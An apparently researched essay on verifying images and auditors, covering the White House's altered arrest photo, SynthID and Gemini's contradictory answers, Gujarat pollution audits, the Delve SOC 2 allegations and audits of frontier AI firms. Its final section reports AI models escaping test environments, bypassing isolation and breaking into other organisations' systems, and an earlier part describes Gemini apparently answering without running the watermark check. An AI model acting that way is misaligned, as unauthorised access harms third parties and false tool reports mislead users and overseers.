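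The White House did not deny altering the picture. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." If the picture was a joke, it was arguably not a false statement. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, who thinks the word "meme" is presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praises the White House's social media team, says that people who spend their lives online recognise a meme instantly. Viewers who don't recognise it see a false photograph from an official source, and Henry concedes that those people's grandparents may be among them, because the picture looks real.

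Levy Armstrong left jail the next day and released a video of the arrest that her husband had shot. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that it lasts more than seven minutes, shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle, and never shows her crying. One agent, who was filming her on a phone, promised that the recording would not be on Twitter and said, "We don't want to create a false narrative." The video agrees with Noem's photograph. This matters because a sceptic could discount a video from Levy Armstrong's own family, but Noem had no reason to make her look dignified.

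The White House faced few consequences after the alteration was exposed. NOTUS found no federal law against altered pictures of people, except one that covers intimate images. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, one defence lawyer said they would have used the picture in the arrested woman's case as evidence of a political prosecution, while another expected no meaningful sanction from a judge. *Trump Faces Scrutiny For Sharing Fake Photo Of The Obamas* (Michelle, 2026) reported that President Trump shared another altered picture in July 2026, which showed the Obamas boarding an Air Force One covered in graffiti.

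### How SynthID works

The Intercept also wanted to know whether someone had used AI to make the change, and turned to SynthID, Google's system of invisible watermarks. SynthID does not look for signs of AI in general, such as odd hands or lighting. It looks for a mark that Google's own tools add to the pictures they make or edit. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks:

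1. The encoder slightly changes the finished picture in a way people cannot see.
2. The decoder later examines a picture and gives it a score, which is high if the mark seems to be present.
3. If the score is above a set threshold, the system reports a watermark. Google chooses the threshold by testing the decoder on example pictures, so that it rarely reports a mark that is not there. The system can also decline to answer in doubtful cases.

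Gowal and colleagues tested a version for outside partners on 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold to allow false alarms in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. After random cropping, compression and other common changes, the decoder found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures. When the changes were most severe, it found the mark in 99.72%.

If the public detector were that accurate, a single result would be nearly conclusive. If the chance that Google's tools made a picture were 50% before the test, then at the lower of the two detection rates, a positive result would raise it to 99.9% and a negative result would lower it to 0.3%.

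### Three answers about one picture

The Intercept got both results for the same picture on the same day (*Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, 2026). Its journalists followed Google's instructions and uploaded the pictures to Gemini, Google's chatbot.

- **First test.** Gemini reported that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House's picture and a cropped copy of it. It described Noem's version as apparently the original.
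- **Second test, some hours later.** Google had been unable to reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. This time Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID. It called the weeping picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
- **Third test, less than an hour after the second.** Gemini reported that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture, though another company's might have.

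An unchanged decoder should give the same file the same score every time, so the chatbot is the most likely cause of the discrepancy. When Google launched the service, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". Gemini seems to have reasoned its way to the second answer without checking for the watermark, and it may have made up the first answer too. But Google can also update the decoder at any time, and one of the tests may have involved a real error.

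Google had the files and could have checked its own records of the tests. It repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question, which the journalists had not kept, and finally told them, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The Intercept corrected its article and headline on 24 January.

Other evidence confirms that the photograph was altered but doesn't show which tool was used. According to EFF, *The New York Times* ran both pictures through a detector from another company, Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. The newspaper also made nearly identical fakes with Gemini and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. If the White House used Grok, the third answer may well have been right.

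### A detector that only its owner can inspect

Anyone can check a certificate's signature, but outsiders cannot run SynthID's decoder themselves, see the score or find out whether Google has changed the threshold. They have to trust Google's answer, which makes Google the trust anchor for every such check.

The secrecy is justified because an attacker with unlimited access to a detector could keep making small changes to a marked picture until the detector no longer found the mark. The attacker could also add a false mark to a genuine photograph of, say, police violence, and officials could then dismiss the photograph as AI-generated. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends extra safeguards, such as several watermarks, before anyone opens a detector to the public. Gowal and colleagues hope to use cryptographic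 signatures to make watermarks publicly detectable, but list this as future work.

As a middle course, Google could give every check a reference number and record the score, the decoder's version and whether the decoder ran. Outsiders would still have to trust Google's record, but a contradiction like the one in January would be much easier to investigate.

The SynthID check is now easier to access. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Google was adding it to its search engine and to Chrome. That month, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID marks to its own pictures and offer a public tool to detect them. The tool reports no conclusion when it finds no mark, which is sensible because the mark may have been lost or the picture may come from a company that does not use SynthID.

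A positive result can still be very useful. In July 2026, Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID mark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

### If the White House had signed the picture

If the White House had attached Content Credentials, the signed records that Nikon's camera adds to its pictures, a verifier would have correctly reported a valid signature from the White House. There would have been no flaw to repair and no stolen key to revoke, because the signer itself wanted the false picture. In the Nikon case, someone got a false picture past an honest signer.

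The signer would have determined whether the record mentioned the tears. Young and colleagues explain that a signer can add a record to an existing file and make its own assertions about where the file came from and what happened to it. Some AI tools attach a record themselves, as Google's Nano Banana Pro has done in the Gemini app since November 2025. An honest publisher would keep that record, so viewers could see that AI had edited the picture, but a dishonest one could instead sign a screenshot, which would not include the record.

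Microsoft's researchers also modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. The Decoder reports that only 20 gave what the researchers call high-confidence results. Even those results cover only a picture's origin and edits, not whether what it shows is true.

If the White House had signed the altered photograph, it could not later have blamed a forger or a hacked account, though it never tried to. A signature from the phone or camera that took the original would have been more useful, because anyone could then have confirmed which version came from that device, provided its signing was more reliable than Nikon's.

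### Origin, alteration and truth

People who ask whether a picture is "real" may be asking who published it, whether anyone changed it, or whether it gives a true account of what happened. The answers are largely independent. The White House did publish its picture, but the content was false. A photograph that nobody has altered can also mislead. In Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, gives the example of a genuine picture of a fire in the Amazon with a caption that places it in Los Angeles.

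| Check | Who published it? | Did anyone change it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Yes, if the signer's key is safe | Changes after signing, and earlier ones only if the record lists them | No |
| SynthID | No | Only if the tool that made the change adds the mark | No |
| Search for earlier copies | Sometimes, by finding the first post | Yes, if the original is online | Only indirectly |
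| Independent video or witness | No | Indirectly | Partly, for what the camera or witness saw |

In January, most of the evidence came from the two low-tech checks at the bottom of the table. The Intercept's image searches found the earliest copies of the original in Noem's posts and of the altered version on the White House account. The video showed how Levy Armstrong had behaved. None of the four checks could test the caption's claim that she had orchestrated "church riots".

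### What false pictures do to belief

Exposing a fake does not fully undo its effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake, in which software had replaced the actor's face, and some of those viewers first read a warning that the video was fake. A control group saw a version in which noise covered the incriminating words.

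In the first experiment, 53% of those who had read the warning judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 12% of the control group. Among the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake, 54% did. The researchers cannot rule out the explanation that participants treated the confession as part of a story, as filmgoers do. Participants also read the warning before seeing the video, whereas many people must have seen the White House's picture before they learned that it was false.

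Labels help somewhat. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that a label on an AI-made picture reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger effect would move an average reader from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th. The labels reduced willingness to share the post by less, 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

### What they do to trust in genuine pictures

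Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, told CBS News that the White House was making it harder for the public to trust anything it shares. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an arrested person wept, and then sees an official photograph of the person weeping. If the publisher never alters pictures, this settles the question. Now suppose that the publisher always posts such a picture when the person did weep, and fakes one in a tenth of the cases when the person did not. The chance that the tears are real is then

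0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

If the publisher fakes half of those cases, it falls to 0.33. A genuine photograph loses as much value as a false one because the reader cannot tell them apart. Readers also have no way to correct a photograph, whereas Argentines could correct their government's inflation figures by adding about ten points.

In an email to NOTUS defending its memes, the White House insisted that pictures of ICE detainees that Trump had shown to reporters that week "were not digitally altered". That may well be true, but the White House was asking to be trusted just after it had posted an arrest photograph altered to add tears.

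Experiments also suggest that warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine material. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 90% of people who saw a real video without a warning judged the official guilty because of it. When the researchers falsely labelled the real video a deepfake, the figure fell to 66%. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the video's average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to +3. The reminder did not measurably change how many people thought the video was fake. Each group had only 38 or 39 people.

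*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups what they assume when they cannot tell whether a picture is real. In one group, 70% said they would lean towards assuming it was AI-generated, and in the other, 89% did. The answers are self-reported, and the question did not mention who had published the picture.

The evidence on official pictures is thin. None of these experiments used an altered photograph from a government account, or measured whether people then believed the same government's genuine photographs less. Research on deepfakes in general is also sparse. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found only eight studies that show a measurable effect on beliefs, and a few of them concern trust in authentic information.

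Opinion polls cannot show whether the altered photograph reduced trust in the government. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults in July and August, found that 13% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about elections and politics, down from 22% in 2024. Trust in information about jobs fell from 25% to 15%, and about health care from 26% to 16%. The survey did not ask about altered pictures, and such a broad decline probably has several causes, including the change of president and the dismissal of the country's chief labour statistician.

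## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Most audited organisations choose and pay their own auditor, as DigiNotar did, which leaves the auditor open to capture. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied auditors of industrial pollution with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. They found that the auditors routinely reported polluting plants as clean (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). False reports fell by about 80% when the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

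In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged a cruder form of the problem at Delve, an American company that helps businesses obtain security reports. The group said that auditors had signed hundreds of nearly identical reports without testing anything. Delve denies the allegations.

Accountants, credit rating agencies and certifiers of food and carbon offsets are mostly paid by the firms they assess, like Gujarat's auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

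### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. It ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors spend about a day at the plant in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. They send their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

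The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

But the plant still chose the auditor and paid the fee. It could look for a lenient auditor and make the payment depend on the result, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little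 as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300).

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The regulator gave most reports only a formal review. Plant owners had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one as a control group. The reformed system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

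1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places in the plant. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but the visits were unannounced. The typical visit came ten days after the audit.
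4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

The colleges had no clients to protect among these plants, because the rules allowed them to audit only a more polluting class.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied. If an auditor reported 140 units of dust, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that reading would be −0.6. The researchers then averaged the scores across the water and air pollutants. Averaging matters because a plant's emissions change from week to week, so a single gap does not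 prove that anyone lied.

### Readings just below the limit

The researchers also needed accurate readings from the control group to judge the ordinary system. Late in the second year, they had the colleges take readings at a sample of the control plants, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator.

The clearest evidence of false reporting is in the readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gases. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors reported 7% of the plants as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks.

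The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. If the cluster had formed because plants spent only as much on cleaning their emissions as the law required, or because industry had persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have shown it too. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters harder on the day. That could explain some low readings, but hardly why so many fell within the same narrow band. Plants in the reformed system also knew the dates, yet the gap between auditors' readings and back-checks there was much smaller.

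The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Apparently, auditors who measured nothing wrote down a number that would attract no attention, whether the plant was dirty or clean. The regulator therefore could not even use the reports to rank the plants.

Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 55.7% of the control group's readings within the limits, and the auditors reported 84.5%. The reform closed most of this gap:

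| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in the auditors' reports, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The 80% figure comes from the third row, where false reports of compliance fell by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. The first two rows show that the auditors still invented some readings, since they reported far more readings just below the limit than were found in the back-checks.

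The same audit firms, with the same staff and equipment, reported differently depending on who had hired them and who might check their work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the ordinary system, so the difference can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the reformed system.

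About 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, which could distort a comparison of reports. The main results barely changed when the researchers gave more weight to plants that resembled the missing ones.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants, including those that had filed no report. The comparison excludes plants that were also in a separate experiment with more frequent inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Air pollution was only 0.05 lower, which could easily be chance.

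A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the overall effect, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and other high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, and this rise could also be due to chance. Some plants were so far over the limits that even a large cut in pollution would not have made them compliant. For example, the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that micro-organisms use up in waste water, was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191. If the average effect on water pollution applied to this measure, the reading would fall by about 61 milligrams per litre. That is a large improvement for a river,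 but these plants would still average more than four times the limit.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's penalties help explain why. Over three years of its own inspections, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Accurate audit reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. Better auditing reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on the auditors' findings.

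### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required a larger sample.

The timing gives some evidence that the accuracy bonus affected reporting. Pollution levels in the reformed group's reports fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. The control group showed no such jump. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, and something else may have changed at the same time. To explain the formula, they had shown auditors how it would have scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have responded to learning that someone was checking their readings, and not only to the money.

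The back-checks may also have made auditors more accurate. When the colleges began visiting control plants late in the second year, auditors whose work at one had recently been checked became more accurate at other control plants. They had probably realised that control plants could now be checked too. In the reformed group, where auditors already expected checks, a recent visit made no difference.

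Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the ordinary one, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plants and taking the readings cost about 26,000. An auditor who cared only about money could have taken the extra fee and continued to invent readings.

### When a false report pays

A rough calculation shows why the changes depend on one another. Suppose that an auditor can either measure a plant's pollution or stay in the office and invent a compliant report. Inventing it pays if

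s + r > p × F

where s is the money saved by not doing the work, r the expected profit from keeping the client, p the chance that a back-check exposes the false report, and F the fine for it.

The estimate for travel and readings puts s at 26,000 rupees, and the ordinary fee is 24,000. The other figures are hypothetical. If the office work costs 14,000, each invented report brings a profit of 10,000. A satisfied plant rehires the auditor for two more years, the most the rules allow, and a dissatisfied one never does, so r is 20,000. The fine is 150,000, and the chance of exposure is 1% without back-checks and 20% with them.

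| | Gain from a false report | Expected fine | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 46,000 | 1,500 | 44,500 |
| Random assignment and central payment only | 26,000 | 1,500 | 24,500 |
| Back-checks only | 46,000 | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| Both | 26,000 | 30,000 | −4,000 |

In the second row, the auditor no longer has any reason to please the plant, but also has no reason to visit it, because an invented report still costs less than a real one and nobody will find out. Changing how auditors are paid therefore achieves much less if nobody repeats their measurements.

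Back-checks alone are also not enough here, because the auditor would risk the fine to keep the client. Under the ordinary system, the regulator would have to check about 31% of reports to make honest reporting more profitable for the auditor. With central payment, which ends the plant's control over the auditor's future work, it would have to check only about 17%.

A plant could wipe out the thin margin in the last row with a bribe of 4,000 rupees. The accuracy bonus helps, because a consistently careful auditor could earn up to 17,500 rupees more per plant than a careless one, which a bribe would also have to cover. The calculation also assumes a separate fine for every false report. In Gujarat, the actual penalty is loss of certification, which is a weaker threat to an auditor who falsifies every report because it can happen only once.

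The experiment had no stated penalty in its first year, yet the reports were more accurate from the start. The auditors presumably feared that the regulator would use the results against them, or that they would lose well-paid work in the second year. That fear might fade if nothing ever happened to auditors who lied.

### Whether the gains lasted

Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The experiment was too short to show this, because neither side had much time in the first two years to learn whom to approach. A permanent scheme would have to guard against collusion, for instance by rotating the colleges or having someone repeat a few of the back-checks. It would also need a permanent source of money, because the researchers had raised the central fund for the study.

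The regulator later extended the reform to the rest of the state, at least in its rules. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped fund the study, the findings led the regulator to change its audit system on 23 January 2015. The regulator now assigns auditors at random and has their work double-checked. 3ie does not mention a central fund, a fixed fee or a bonus. If plants still negotiate the fee, they could again push it below the cost of the work, and an honest auditor would lose money on every visit.

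The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, but they call the figures far from definitive. They counted only equipment when estimating what plants spent on reducing pollution.

An auditor's reputation may be a cheaper safeguard, but only if the client wants an accurate report. A large, well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They add that in the United States, reports have not been of reliably high quality without supervision, even in markets with a few large firms.

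### SOC 2 reports and who may sign them

Companies that store or process other companies' data, such as cloud and payroll providers, often have to show their customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An auditor gives an opinion in the report on whether the provider has suitable security measures, known as controls, and whether they work. The report can also cover privacy, confidentiality, and whether the system is available and processes data correctly. In the more demanding version, Type II, the auditor has to test the controls over a period, often several months.

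Under state law, only a licensed certified public accountant may sign a SOC 2 report, Amy Pawlicki explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Pawlicki is a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which publishes the magazine and sets the standards the signer must follow. She objects to the common phrase "SOC 2 certification" because a certificate suggests that every holder has passed the same test, whereas a SOC 2 report describes one company's controls and how the auditor tested them. The report is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of financial accounts.

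Dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence for these reports. The institute approves of such tools in principle, because they save auditors from sorting through piles of screenshots. It is concerned about vendors that promise a report within weeks or even hours and also send the client to an auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, which appeared the month before the allegations against Delve, reports that some vendors had built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with operations overseas. One experienced auditor complained that any five reports from such a firm would be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Established accountants have a commercial interest in criticising cheap rivals, but this complaint is specific enough to check.

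The conflict of interest may be worse here than in Gujarat. An auditor who annoys a vendor could lose every client the vendor sends, rather than the one client a Gujarat auditor lost by annoying a plant.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to get companies through security audits in days. In December 2025 several hundred of its clients received an email claiming that the company had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. An employee of one client then investigated with people at other clients and published the results in March under the name DeepDelver.

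DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Clients could also publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. During negotiations, the company cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second security audit and a penetration test. When DeepDelver approached one of the certification firms directly, a director allegedly offered both audits for less than $2,000.

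The leak contained 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on laptops and other devices in 493 of those reports. Nearly all also shared a grammatical mistake and a meaningless description of the client's computer systems. The one exception had its own description of the company but, according to DeepDelver, the same tests and conclusions as the others. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reported the case's best-known figure, 493 out of 494, as the number of reports that were nearly identical, but DeepDelver's figure counted only reports that contained the shared sentence.

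Shared sentences prove only that the reports came from a template, which is not improper in itself. The results of the tests are more telling. There were 259 Type II reports in the leak, and according to DeepDelver every one stated that there had been no significant changes in the roles or responsibilities of key staff during the period. Suppose that each company had a 95% chance of getting through the period without such a change. The chance that all 259 did so would be

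0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or less than two in a million. Some of the files were tests or duplicates, but even for 100 separate companies the chance would be only 0.6%. If the files are as DeepDelver describes them, it is very hard to believe that an auditor looked into this question at each company.

The order of events supports the same conclusion. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and favourable conclusions before the client had described its own business. Someone had filled one row of the spreadsheet with the letter g, apparently as a test, which produced a draft for a company called "g" that included an auditor's report.

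DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms made this possible by signing whatever Delve sent them. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months had gone through one of two firms, both Indian businesses with little more than postal addresses in the United States. The drafts already carried the licence number of one of these firms, Accorp. When DeepDelver compared finished reports with their drafts, the only change was the signature.

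DeepDelver is anonymous and hostile to Delve, and many of its claims about who knew what rest on inference. But the group published the files, so others can repeat the comparison. It also admits that its own employer adopted security policies it knew to be untrue, and said nothing when the software used them to give customers false answers.

### Delve's denial and what has followed

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the December email was "AI-generated" and contained "falsified claims", and that their reports were still valid. In the same message, which DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. The leaked files are therefore probably genuine, though they may not prove the allegations. AIChief reports that Delve called the March post "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims".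 According to Development Corporate, Delve describes itself as an automation platform that provides templates to auditors, and Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

The defence would be good if auditors had tested each client and corrected the template where necessary. Delve could support it by publishing the auditors' working papers for a few clients, with their permission.

AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the accountants' institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor, which it does not name. The institute can act against its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator, an early backer, cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. None of these developments is a finding of fraud,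 so the central claims remain allegations.

Clients may suffer even if they were deceived. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be legally liable. Those companies' customers could have protected themselves by reading the reports more carefully. DeepDelver recalls that many large buyers never opened the report, while others asked for the underlying evidence. DeepDelver's company could not supply it and lost several contracts.

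The accounting profession regularly checks auditors through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. In California, every firm that provides accounting and auditing services must undergo a peer review every three years, according to the Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*. A reviewer who looked at only one SOC 2 report might find nothing wrong with it, because identical risk assessments and tests show up only when reports are compared. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that the AICPA told reviewers in May to look at a firm's use of outside software and at how quickly it finishes its reports. If these raise concerns, the reviewer may select several reports, often about five, and compare them. A firm whose reports share identical risk assessments and tests will probably fail to meet the standards and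 may have to let an outsider review its finished work.

This should catch firms that copy carelessly, but peer review does not reach signers who never enrolled or have no licence, though Pawlicki points out that such signers are breaking state law. Comparing texts also cannot expose reports that are worded differently but equally untested, which any writing software could now produce. It would be closer to Gujarat's back-checks if a second auditor visited a few clients and repeated some of the tests, such as checking whether laptop disks are encrypted. DeepDelver says that a few laptops at its own company had unencrypted disks.

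## Who checks the auditors of frontier AI companies

In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The US government's own evaluator has stopped publishing its research. Private groups such as METR investigate AI companies without taking their money. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

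### What the companies promised the White House

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Elon Musk also signed, for a company that appears as xAI in reports from September and as SpaceX in those from December. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

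1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

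The accord followed several incidents in which models had got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The best known was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the OpenAI model responsible had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

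The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The promise about the board is weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

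Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit then took years. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the one for the minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the controls against.

The companies will hire the auditors and have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards for AI safety. According to Mascellino's description of the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The accord does not appear to require anyone to publish the findings, or to give the auditor a right to see particular models, documents or staff.

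It is also unclear what would happen if a company failed an audit or never held one. The board committee is supposed to see that faults are corrected, but the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Stan's earlier *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

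Four layers sound like a lot of protection, but all of them depend on the same company. Suppose that the internal team and the external auditor each miss a serious fault one time in five. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose that there is also a 10% chance that the company's management presses both of them to keep quiet. The chance that the board never hears of the fault is then

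0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136,

or about 14%. The board committee does not reduce this figure, because it learns of the fault only from the other two.

Managers sometimes override their staff. Duball cites a report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An outside auditor might have backed those employees up, but only if it could risk annoying the client.

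### What the audit firms say

The strongest criticism of the accord comes from firms that would like to do the audits. Desai (2026), chief executive of one such firm, Schellman, argues in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them. It could also agree to a narrow assignment, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system.

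Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and have their own work reviewed. A commentary from A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case. Its summary in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) acknowledges a commercial benefit, since a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals.

Both firms would gain from strict entry requirements, particularly if these favoured established auditors over small research groups. Their description of the gap still seems accurate, since Mascellino and Deutscher mention no such definitions in their accounts of the accord either. It is unclear whether the firms' own methods would fill the gap. Desai praises a new service that combines SOC 2, the type of security report at the centre of the Delve allegations, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The tests follow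 a standard from AIUC, a start-up. Deutscher notes that several prominent AI companies gave input on the standard, so auditors may measure some companies against a standard that those companies helped to write.

### CAISSI, the government's evaluator

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small division of the US Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. AI companies do not hire it, so it cannot lose a client by reporting something unwelcome. But it depends on the administration, which controls its leadership and has its own reasons to want good news about American AI.

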